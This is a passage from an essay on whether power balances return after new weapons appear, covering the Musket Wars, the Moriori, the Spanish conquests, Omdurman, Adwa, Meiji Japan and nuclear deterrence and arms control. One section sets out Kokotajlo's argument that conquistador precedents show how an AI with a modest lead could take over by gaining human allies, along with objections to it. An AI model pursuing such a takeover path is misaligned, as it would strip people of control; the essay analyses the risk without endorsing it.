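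Prices then fell, and the other tribes caught up. Using shipping lists in Sydney newspapers, Hepburn-Roper counts over 18,000 muskets exported to New Zealand in the 1830s, about one for every five or six people. Tribes also redesigned the pā, their fortified village. An outer fence slowed attackers at close range while defenders fired from a trench behind an inner fence. Later builders angled the fences so that defenders could shoot along them, much as Italian engineers had done with bastions. They also used bundles of green flax to deaden enemy shot.

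Hongi died of a wound in 1828, and that year Waikato warriors raided north into the region Ngāpuhi had dominated. Ngāpuhi's lead had lasted about ten years. Te Papa dates uneasy truces between the tribes to around 1830, when almost all of them had muskets. Exhaustion contributed too. NZHistory's *End of the wars* describes war-weary rivals looking for a way to make peace without losing face, which gave Christian missionaries more influence. Some tribes went on fighting until 1845.

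The historian Angela Ballara argues that the tribes would have fought over old grievances even without muskets, and that guns only made the fighting more destructive. NZHistory reports that she and the historian James Belich think potatoes contributed more to the bloodshed than muskets did. For ritual reasons, men had to grow the traditional sweet potato themselves, but women and slaves could grow the new European potato. That left men free to fight for longer, with food they could carry on distant raids. The tribes also traded potatoes for muskets, so it is difficult to separate the effects of the two.

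The death toll is uncertain as well. Te Ara gives about 20,000 deaths from direct and indirect causes. In Te Ara's *Population changes, 1769–1840*, the demographers Ian Pool and Tahu Kukutai suggest perhaps 700 war deaths a year from 1810 to 1840, or about 21,000 in total. But they put deaths from all causes at 4,000 a year and think new diseases killed more people than war did. In *Ongoing endeavour to establish NZ's 1769 population* (2019), Simon Chapple trusts none of these figures. He found estimates from 300 to 2,000 war deaths a year, with no coherent method behind them. He also thinks 200,000 or more Māori may have been alive in 1769, twice the usual figure. If so, 20,000 deaths would be about a tenth of the population rather than a fifth.

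RNZ estimates that the wars killed, injured, enslaved or displaced about 50,000 people. The area around modern Auckland was mostly empty from 1825 to 1835 because its people had fled from Ngāpuhi. Hongi seldom kept the land of those he defeated, since he fought mainly to avenge earlier losses, but other leaders did. Many of these changes became permanent after Britain took over New Zealand in 1840, because the Native Land Court later ruled that tribal boundaries should be those of 1840, by which time most of the fighting had ended. A tribe that lost its land in the 1820s could therefore have plenty of guns by 1835 and be as strong as its neighbors, yet still have no legal claim to its old home.

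### The Moriori

The truces among the mainland tribes did not help people outside the arms race. In the early 1820s Waikato tribes drove the Ngāti Toa tribe out of its home on the west coast. Ngāti Toa and its allies moved south and took land from others, as Keane recounts in *Musket wars*. The allies later quarreled over resources, and two of them, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, decided to look elsewhere. In November and December 1835 about 900 of their people sailed on a European ship to Rēkohu, the largest of the Chatham Islands, some 800 kilometers east of New Zealand.

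The islands belonged to the Moriori, who had lived for centuries under a law against killing that they traced to an ancestor called Nunuku. They fed the newcomers and nursed those who fell sick on the voyage. When the newcomers showed they meant to take the islands, about 1,000 Moriori men met to discuss what to do. According to Te Ara's *The British*, the younger men wanted to fight and pointed out that they outnumbered the newcomers two to one. The elders answered that Nunuku's law was a covenant with their gods, and the elders prevailed.

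The invaders killed about 300 people, roughly a sixth of the population, and enslaved the rest. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, many of them from European diseases, and only 101 Moriori were alive in 1862. In 1870 the Native Land Court awarded more than 97 percent of the land to the conquerors, most of whom had already gone back to the mainland. The Moriori survived, although many people later believed they had died out. Te Tari Whakatau, the government office that handles Māori and Moriori land claims, lists about 1,700 registered members.

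Guns explain only part of this, since the Moriori had the numbers to resist and chose not to. But even if they had decided to fight, they would have had only weeks to find muskets or allies. Their case shows that balance can return to a system after some of its members have lost everything. By 1836 muskets no longer gave any mainland tribe a great advantage over its neighbors, but this balance was among tribes that had survived the previous 20 years. Two of those tribes had just conquered the Moriori, who had taken no part in the arms race.

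### Mexico and Peru

Māori tribes could buy muskets from European traders, but the Aztecs and Incas first met European weapons in the hands of people who wanted to conquer them. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred Spaniards, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in August 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor Atahualpa at a meeting, and took the capital, Cuzco, about a year later.

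The Spaniards had steel swords, armor, horses and a few guns. The guns took about two minutes to reload, so they fought mostly with swords. Horses probably mattered more than guns, because infantry that has never faced cavalry has no drill for stopping a charge. The Incas learned to deal with horses and later won some battles in the open, but too late to bring back the empire. A small Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.

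Weapons alone could not have taken Tenochtitlan. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, puts Cortés's force in the final assault at about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. Roughly 99 percent of the army that defeated the Aztecs was local. Many of these troops came from the city of Tlaxcala, a longtime enemy of the Aztecs. Its leaders joined a weaker newcomer against the strongest state nearby, as balance-of-power theory recommends. The Spaniards later broke their treaties and ruled the whole region, although Tlaxcala kept some privileges. In Peru, Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother and found allies on the losing side.

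Disease helped the Spaniards too. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed Cuitláhuac, the Aztec ruler who had just driven Cortés out of the capital. It also killed many of Cortés's allies. The fall of about 90 percent in the native population that historians often cite took around a century and several epidemics, so most of it came after the conquest. Smallpox had weakened the Aztecs by 1521, but they still fielded a very large army.

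My own reading of causes aside, the safest conclusion is that each of these factors needed the others.

A thousand Spaniards could not have besieged a city the size of Tenochtitlan without allies, and Tlaxcala would have had little reason to back them if they had fought no better than anyone else.

### Conquistadors as a precedent for AI takeover

Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, studied these conquests to answer some researchers' argument that an AI could take over the world only if it became stronger than everyone else combined. He replied that Cortés and Pizarro started with almost nothing by comparison and still won. His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the early 1500s, against opponents whose technology was close to his own.

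Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' technology was better, but not overwhelmingly so, and that experience gave them the rest of their advantage. Pizarro could copy Cortés's example, and the Portuguese had spent a century building forts along the African coast. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes takeover as largely diplomatic, with each victory bringing new allies for the next fight. An AI with a modest lead might likewise gain power through the people who chose to work with it.

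The researcher Matthew Barnett objected that disease, rather than technology or strategy, explains the American conquests. Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that even a 90 percent loss of strength would have left the Aztecs and Incas far stronger on paper than the Spaniards. Barnett replied that this missed the point, because a society that loses 90 percent of its people no longer has a working chain of command. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. Mexico's population declined slowly, which supports Kokotajlo's argument about numbers, though the death of a ruler in the middle of a war supports Barnett's point about command.

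Barnett also objects that Afonso mostly took trading ports, not whole civilizations. That weakens the one case in which disease was not a factor.

Others thought Kokotajlo underestimated the technology. The AI researcher Daniel Filan suggested that armor that Aztec weapons could not pierce was close to a godlike power. Kokotajlo replied that many Spaniards swapped their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, and that the Aztecs nearly wiped them out several times. When someone asked about conquistadors who failed, he guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas and starved. Anyone who looks only at famous conquerors will overestimate how often conquest works.

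A reader called Pongo asked why, if each conquest makes the next one easier, nobody has ever conquered the whole world. Kokotajlo answered that empires get harder to hold together as they grow, because messages take longer to arrive and distant subjects feel less loyalty. The three cases refute the claim that a conqueror must begin with more power than everyone else combined, but they are much weaker evidence about how likely a small force with a modest lead is to win.

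### Machine guns in Sudan

The followers of the Mahdi, a religious leader who rebelled against Egyptian rule in Sudan in 1881, began with few modern weapons. In 1883 they destroyed a better-equipped Egyptian army led by a British officer and captured its rifles and cannon. In 1885 they took Khartoum.

Thirteen years later, that was not nearly enough. On September 2, 1898, at Omdurman, between 35,000 and 50,000 Mahdist troops attacked a British-led army of 25,800 across open ground in daylight. The British had Maxim machine guns, modern artillery and gunboats on the Nile. About 12,000 Mahdists died and 13,000 were wounded. The British-led army had 48 dead and 382 wounded, or about one death for every 250 Mahdist deaths. In November 1899 a smaller force caught up with the Mahdists' ruler and killed him, losing three men, and the Mahdist state ended.

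Organization decided much of this before the fighting began. The British commander, Herbert Kitchener, had built a railway across the desert to bring up his guns and supplies. About two-thirds of his men were Egyptian or Sudanese, so he too relied on local troops. The Mahdists still had captured rifles, but they lacked the industry to keep them useful. Their workshops made poor ammunition, and Britain and Egypt held the main port through which they might have bought more.

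### Ethiopia and Japan

Ethiopia, Sudan's neighbor, defeated a European army two years before Omdurman. On March 1, 1896, at Adwa, the emperor Menelik II led perhaps 100,000 men, most of them with firearms, against about 17,000 troops under Italian command. Around 6,000 men on the Italian side and several thousand Ethiopians died. Italy recognized Ethiopia's independence later that year.

Menelik had competing suppliers. In 1890 European governments agreed to restrict sales of modern firearms across most of tropical Africa, but France and Russia had reasons to frustrate Italy and kept him supplied. Many of his rifles had come from Italy, before the two countries fell out over a treaty that made Ethiopia a protectorate in its Italian text but not in its Amharic one. He could also raise troops from across a large country. A cattle plague and famine had, by some estimates, killed a third of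 Ethiopia's people a few years earlier, so a society can suffer enormous losses and still fight if its government holds together.

Luck also helped Menelik win. His army was running short of food and might soon have gone home, but the Italian commander attacked under pressure from Rome, and his columns lost contact with each other in the night. But Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and mustard gas, and occupied Ethiopia until 1941.

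Japan had more time and a warning. Its rulers learned of China's defeat in the Opium War through Dutch and Chinese traders, and in 1842 they softened a standing order to fire on foreign ships. Atahualpa, by contrast, had probably never heard of Cortés. When American warships arrived in 1853 to demand trade, Japan signed unequal treaties instead of fighting a war it would have lost. The Western powers mostly wanted trade from Japan rather than territory, which gave it decades to prepare.

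Reformers overthrew the Tokugawa government in 1868 and ruled in the name of Emperor Meiji. They abolished the lords' domains in 1871, and in 1873 they introduced conscription and a national land tax. They hired French and German advisers for the army and British ones for the navy, and built arsenals and shipyards so that Japan could make its own weapons. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

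| Society | Threat became clear | Decisive test | Interval | Access to new weapons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aztec Empire | 1519 | 1521 | 2 years | Almost none | Fell |
| Inca Empire | 1532 | 1533 | 1 year | Almost none | Fell |
| Waikato tribes | 1818 | 1828 | 10 years | Bought from traders | Recovered after heavy losses |
| Moriori | 1835 | 1835 | Weeks | None | Enslaved |
| Mahdist state | 1884 | 1898 | 14 years | Captured guns, poor ammunition | Fell |
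| Ethiopia | 1868 | 1896 | 28 years | Bought from rival powers | Independent until 1936 |
| Japan | 1853 | 1905 | 52 years | Bought, then made at home | Became a great power |

The dates involve some judgment. Ethiopia's interval, for example, starts with a British expedition that defeated an earlier emperor in 1868. Even so, the societies that recovered generally had at least a decade and a willing arms supplier. The Mahdists had more time than the Waikato tribes but no reliable supplier. Ethiopia and Japan also had governments that could buy weapons year after year, and enemies who stopped short of total conquest at the first attempt.

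Japan stayed independent, but the Tokugawa government fell and the samurai lost their privileges and stipends. Japan also annexed two of its neighbors, the Ryukyu kingdom in 1879 and Korea in 1910, using the kinds of weapons and institutions it had adopted to avoid foreign rule itself.

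## Did nuclear weapons lead to a stable balance?

Societies that lacked a new weapon have often lost land or independence to neighbors who had it. The Soviet Union lacked the atomic bomb for four years while its main rival had it, but lost neither. It then built its own, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is probably the best precedent for expecting balance to return after a new technology. But the nuclear balance works only because each side can destroy the other, and people who have studied its worst moments disagree about how much of its success was luck.

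### The American monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. It had very few bombs for several years afterward. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official totals. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher totals, but the official ones are probably more accurate because they come from the government's own records.

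| Year | Official total | Gartner's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

The Soviet Union had good nuclear physicists but only a small bomb project until Hiroshima, when Stalin made it the country's top priority. The historian David Holloway, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview*, puts the project's workforce in 1951 at over 600,000. About half of them were looking for uranium or mining it, because in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough. Uranium turned up in many places once people searched, including a large deposit in the Soviet zone of Germany. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, had wrongly believed that the West controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium.

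Spies helped too. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and their first bomb was nearly a copy of it. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate that he saved them between six months and two years. Holloway thinks the Soviets could have built a bomb without spies, but more slowly. Soviet scientists searching Germany in 1945 also came across 100 tons of hidden uranium oxide, which may have helped almost as much. The project's scientific director thought it saved a year in building the first reactor.

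The Soviet Union first tested a nuclear bomb on August 29, 1949. In 1946 the CIA had estimated that the Soviets might produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953, so the American monopoly ended earlier than the agency expected. American planes were collecting air samples to detect a test. According to the National Security Archive, 111 alerts were false alarms caused by earthquakes and other natural events before the 112th came from the Soviet test.

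In January 1950, four days after Fuchs confessed, Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb to continue, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). Fuchs had attended a secret 1946 conference on the hydrogen bomb, but the design discussed there turned out not to work, so he probably gave the Soviets little help in building one. The United States tested a two-stage hydrogen device, in which a fission bomb sets off a separate fusion stage, in November 1952. The Soviets tested a simpler bomb that used some fusion nine months later, and a two-stage bomb in November 1955.

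| Weapon | First | Matched | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb, tested | US, July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb, tested | US, November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |
| Intercontinental missile, tested | USSR, August 1957 | November 1958 | 15 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads, in service | US, 1970 | About 1975 | 5 years |

Norris (2013) concludes in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that the Soviets eventually matched every American technical lead, and that the United States could never take advantage of a lead while it lasted.

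### The case for striking first

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Their reasoning was that war with the Soviet Union was likely anyway, and that it would be much worse once both sides had the bomb. If a war now would cost *C*₁ and a later one *C*₂, and *p* is the chance that the later war happens, then someone who counts only losses should attack now when

*C*₁ < *p* × *C*₂

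If the later war would be ten times as destructive, even a chance slightly above 10 percent is enough to favor attacking now, which is why otherwise sensible people could find the idea persuasive. But the inequality assumes that one attack would remove the threat for good and that nothing else could make the later war less likely. It also treats killing people now as equivalent to a risk that others will die later.

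Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, shows that preventive war had support near the top of the armed forces. In December 1947 an official board that studied the atomic tests at Bikini advised that the United States must be ready to attack before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked those paragraphs for the president's attention without objecting to them. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said publicly that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterward General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force removed him from his post.

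Others, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, preferred a threat. Between 1945 and 1948, Russell mostly argued for an ultimatum that the Soviets accept international control of atomic energy or face war while only the West had the bomb. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) instead describes him as having proposed preventive nuclear strikes.

### Why the United States held back

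For most of its nuclear monopoly, the United States could not have won a war quickly. In September 1945 the air force asked for between 123 and 466 bombs, but the country had material for only one or two, according to the nuclear history blog Restricted Data. In 1947 planners thought they would need about 400 to defeat the Soviet Union. *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) recounts that Truman learned the true size of the stockpile that year, and that someone in the room recalled him looking "grim and gray". There were also too few trained teams to assemble the bombs on hand.

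Delivering the bombs was also a problem. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) counts 22 bombers able to carry an atomic bomb in 1947. Broiler, a war plan from that year, assigned 34 bombs to 24 Soviet cities, including seven to Moscow. Some targets were too far away for the crews to fly back. Many target folders held outdated or inaccurate information, because the United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union before 1949 and relied heavily on interviews with former enemy soldiers.

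It was also unclear whether the bombs would end a war. In 1949 a military committee estimated that attacks on 70 cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but might make the population more determined to fight. The Soviet Union had lost 26 or 27 million people in World War II and still won.

Meanwhile the Soviet army could have occupied much of Western Europe. Battle counts 175 Soviet divisions in 1948, plus 75 from Eastern European allies, against fewer than 20 Western ones. This probably exaggerates the difference. *Sword and Shield*, a set of university lecture notes, puts Soviet forces at a little over 3 million in 1947 and American forces at about 1.5 million. Even so, an American attack would have put America's allies in great danger, so there was already some deterrence before the Soviets had a bomb.

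The monopoly was not much use for making threats, either. In September 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told the Soviet foreign minister that he would pull an atomic bomb "out of my hip pocket" unless the Soviets stopped stalling. Their conference ended without agreement. In 1948 the Soviets blockaded West Berlin even though only the United States had the bomb.

Weakness can't be the whole explanation, because the United States kept a huge advantage after 1949 and still did not attack. By 1953 it had 1,169 nuclear weapons, and the Soviets could still do little damage to American cities. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing "except peace", and at the end of 1954 Eisenhower's government formally rejected preventive war. Gentile also thinks that the American ideal of never striking the first blow kept preventive war from becoming official policy. A different government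 might have attacked, so the Soviet Union survived its weakest period partly because the United States chose not to.

### Balance through deterrence

The balance that followed came from deterrence, since neither side found a way to stop a nuclear attack. In the Second World War, air defenses that shot down a tenth of the bombers on each raid could wreck a bombing campaign, because only about 35 percent of the original crews would be left after ten raids. But a defense that stopped 900 of 1,000 nuclear warheads would still let through enough to destroy the country's largest cities. The cost ratio between attack and defense shifted heavily in favor of attack in 1945 and has stayed there.

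The strategist Bernard Brodie argued in 1946 that the main purpose of armed forces must now be to prevent wars rather than win them. American military planners took longer to accept this. Gentile finds that their plans up to 1950 aimed to win a war by destroying Soviet industry, and that Truman later described those years as if deterrence had already been the policy.

In 1959 Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, pointed out that nuclear weapons deter nobody if a surprise attack can destroy them. A country with all its bombers on a few airfields may even invite an attack. To deter one, a country needs a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. The superpowers therefore put missiles in concrete silos and in submarines, which are very hard to find. Norris writes that until the early 1990s, about a third of America's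 strategic bombers stood ready to take off within 15 minutes.

Some simple arithmetic helps here. Suppose a country has *N* missiles in silos, its enemy aims *k* warheads at each, and each warhead has an independent chance *q* of destroying its target. The expected number of surviving missiles is

*N* × (1 − *q*)^*k*

If an attacker aims two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, 40 missiles survive. That is a nearly perfect attack by military standards, yet the attacker might lose 40 cities, before counting any missiles on submarines. Missiles with many warheads worried people because an attacker could use them to destroy more missiles than it launched. An attacker whose missiles carry one warhead each must use 2,000 of them to destroy 960. If they carry ten each, it needs only 200, and a first strike looks much more tempting.

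A country can have second-strike capability with fewer weapons than its rival. The United States had 22,229 nuclear weapons in 1961, several times as many as the Soviets, and its leaders still did not want to lose even a few cities. Deterrence is therefore easier to restore than parity, but it lasts only while the retaliatory forces can hide or survive an attack. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI might one day locate submarines and mobile missiles.

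### Why missile defense can make things worse

A missile defense can be dangerous because it helps a country that attacks first much more than one that waits. Suppose one side in the example builds a defense that can stop 50 missiles. If its enemy fires first, with all 1,000, the defense makes almost no difference. If the side with the defense fires first, its enemy has 40 missiles left, and the defense might stop all of them. In a crisis, this gives each side a new reason to fire early. In peacetime, it gives the side without a defense a reason to build more missiles.

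When Americans put this argument to the Soviet premier Aleksei Kosygin in 1967, he replied that weapons that save lives did not cause the arms race. His reaction is understandable, because a limited defense could stop a missile launched by accident, or a few from a small nuclear power. But a rival has to plan years ahead, and can't easily tell how far a limited system will grow.

The Soviets eventually agreed to limit missile defenses. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited each superpower to two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and in 1974 they reduced this to one. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, while the United States closed its only site, in North Dakota, within months of finishing it. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002 to build defenses against smaller powers such as North Korea.

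In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which was supposed to make nuclear missiles obsolete, partly with weapons in space. The United States spent roughly $30 billion on it in a decade and never deployed a shield. A panel of the American Physical Society concluded in 1987 that it would take at least ten more years of research to find out whether lasers and particle beams could stop missiles. Cheap decoys were another difficulty. In space there is no air to slow a light balloon, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead and can look much like one. SDI met neither of the conditions that Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, set for deploying a defense: that it could survive an attack, and that adding to it would cost less than adding the missiles to overwhelm it.

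In 1986 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons at Reykjavik, but the talks broke down over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile defense system, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. The American interceptors now in Alaska and California have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests. The Trump administration plans a much larger system, Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

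### Cuba and the false alarm of 1983

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviets were installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. On October 27 American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, and by some accounts the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo until Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, calmed him down. Witnesses disagree about how close he came to firing.

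American ignorance about the Soviet forces on land was more dangerous. President John F. Kennedy's military chiefs were urging him to bomb and invade Cuba, unaware that Soviet forces there already had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons that they could have used against a landing. Kennedy instead chose a bargain in which the Soviets would remove their missiles, and the United States would promise not to invade and quietly take its own missiles out of Turkey. Deterrence made both leaders cautious, but Kennedy made his decisions while badly mistaken about what an invasion would face.

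On September 26, 1983, less than a month after the Soviets shot down a South Korean airliner, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Investigators later found that its satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches.

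The common claim that Petrov saved the world may be too strong, since he had no authority to launch anything and his superiors would have looked for confirmation from ground radar. But they would have had only minutes to do so, at one of the tensest points of the Cold War. Norris thinks it was lucky that nothing like the Cuban missile crisis happened later, when both the Soviet Union and the United States had mature nuclear forces.

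### Waltz and Sagan

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought nuclear weapons had made the world safer, and in 1981 he argued that their slow spread to more countries might be a good thing. He reasoned that leaders start wars when they expect to win without losing too much, and that they often misjudge their chances. That mistake is much harder to make with nuclear weapons, because anyone can see that losing several cities would outweigh whatever the war might gain. He thought even a small arsenal should be enough to deter an attack, provided the enemy can't be sure of destroying all of it.

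Scott Sagan replied that governments do not control their weapons as a single rational person would. Military organizations follow routines, protect their own interests and hide their mistakes. They may also favor preventive war or neglect to protect their own missiles, unless civilians make them do otherwise. His evidence includes the American officers who wanted to attack in the 1940s.

For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan searched American military records for accidents. During the Cuban crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off an alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Precautions could also cause accidents. The air force kept a bomber circling over its warning radar at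 Thule, Greenland, to report whether an attack had destroyed the station. In 1968 that bomber crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs on board. If one had exploded, the warning system would have detected much the same signs as in a Soviet attack.

Waltz could answer that none of these accidents led to war. India and Pakistan, which both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, have since provided more evidence for both Waltz and Sagan. Nuclear weapons didn't prevent them from fighting a war in 1999, but may have helped keep it limited. SIPRI reports that in May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and that both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. Waltz seems to be right about how leaders behave when they understand their situation. But most of Sagan's cases involve leaders who don't, or subordinates who have to decide, and Waltz says much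 less about those.

Eighty years without a nuclear war is too short a record to show whether the balance is stable. If the chance of war were a constant *r* each year, the chance of avoiding war for 80 years would be (1 − *r*)^80. At 1 percent a year this is 45 percent, so the peaceful record would be no surprise. At 2 percent it is 20 percent, and at 3 percent about 9 percent. We can fairly confidently reject a constant risk of 4 percent or more. But even a risk of 1 percent a year means a 63 percent chance of war over a century, which hardly anyone would call stable. In reality the risk was surely higher in 1962 than in 1995, and the worst outcomes would have left fewer people to study the record.

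### Why only nine states have the bomb

In 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. The basic physics has been public for decades, so secrecy explains little of why so few countries have the weapons.

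The difficulty of making the material explains much more. A bomb needs either plutonium, which countries make in reactors and then separate from highly radioactive fuel, or uranium enriched from its natural 0.7 percent uranium-235 to about 90 percent. Uranium's two main isotopes are chemically almost identical and differ in mass by only about 1 percent, so separating them takes thousands of fast centrifuges or some equally demanding plant. Groves was wrong to rely on a shortage of ore, but processing it is still difficult, and inspectors can look for signs of that work. A thief can copy a trained AI model like any other file, without the manufacturing that a stolen bomb design still requires.

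The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 added rules and inspections. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them, and the five that then had them promised to work toward disarmament. Nearly all countries have joined, but Israel, India and Pakistan never did, and North Korea left in 2003. The treaty probably works best on countries that are undecided about building nuclear weapons, because it assures them that their neighbors are not building them either.

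Many of the countries most able to build a bomb also had less need of one. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and the United States stopped secret programs in South Korea and Taiwan by threatening to withdraw its support. Such protection depends on other countries keeping their promises. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. France is now discussing nuclear cooperation with Germany, Britain and others.

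Military attacks on nuclear programs have had mixed results. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Syria did not rebuild. Iraq started a much larger secret program, which inspectors uncovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States considered attacking China's program in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

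### Arms control and arsenals in late 2026

The superpowers built far more nuclear weapons than they needed for deterrence. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 and had fallen to 3,748 by September 2023, according to the NNSA, the agency that maintains it. Treaties account for part of the reduction. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of missiles, and START I in 1991 made deep cuts in long-range weapons.

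The last of these agreements, New START, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in over 50 years (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Donald Trump turned him down and called for a treaty that includes China.

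SIPRI estimates that the nine nuclear states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, with 2,100 to 2,200 of them on high alert. The total is still falling because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads, but the number available for use rose by about 130 in a year. China has around 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) think China may now keep up to 34 warheads with its operational forces, apparently to strengthen its second-strike capability.

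A third large arsenal makes numerical balance harder. Three countries can't each have as many warheads as the other two combined unless all three have none. All three could still keep a secure second strike with arsenals of quite different sizes. But American advocates of more weapons already point to China's new deployments, and China refuses to negotiate limits while its arsenal is so much smaller.

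On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one. They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this useful but far from enough, because the same countries have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without results. The leaders set no timetable and announced no talks on reducing their arsenals. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

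## Do long-run data show that balance is the normal outcome?

People who cite the atomic bomb as evidence that balance returns, or the Moriori as evidence that it doesn't, are choosing cases that favor their side. A fairer test would look at every war, or every group of competing states, over a long period. Several researchers have tried this, using war deaths since 1400, the fate of ancient and Asian state systems, and the spread of weapons over nearly 10,000 years. They reach different conclusions, largely because they measure different things.

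### Six centuries of war deaths

Tabarrok relies on a graph of war deaths per head from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies widely from year to year but has almost no long-run trend. He asks why it was about the same in 1640, when soldiers fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft. No invention since 1650 has pushed the rate far outside its earlier range. He adds that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any noticeable change in biological attacks.

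He concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance between attack and defense has the burden of proof. He expects AI to transform society, much as the Industrial Revolution did. He also allows that AI might cross a threshold that earlier technologies never reached, but he wants a lot of evidence before he believes it.

His tentative explanation is that attackers are also defenders. Invaders have to hold what they conquer, and hackers have to protect their own computers. A new weapon that makes attack easier makes life harder for everyone who owns something, including its users. The Ngāpuhi experienced this in 1828, when Waikato warriors raided north with muskets of their own.

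This is a good reason to expect that two rivals with the same weapon will stay roughly level. It doesn't apply during the years when only one of them has the weapon, and even level rivals may be quicker to strike first if attacking takes few resources. It also doesn't apply to a killer with nothing to defend, or to an AI that is immune to its own weapons.

### The price of a countermeasure

Tabarrok also argues that a navy will buy any working defense that costs less than the ship it protects. He bases this on the failed predictions of "peak oil". In the early 2000s many writers expected economies to collapse as oil ran short. They projected rising prices but ignored how buyers would respond. A buyer pays at most the new oil price, and many pay less because they find a substitute. If oil goes from $100 to $200 a barrel, a plastics maker that can use $150 of vegetable oil instead will switch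 and lose $50 rather than $100.

He treats the $10 billion aircraft carrier and the $10,000 of drones in the same way. If *V* is what the owner would lose and *D* is the cost of the cheapest defense that works, the owner pays whichever is smaller:

cost to the defender = min(*V*, *D*)

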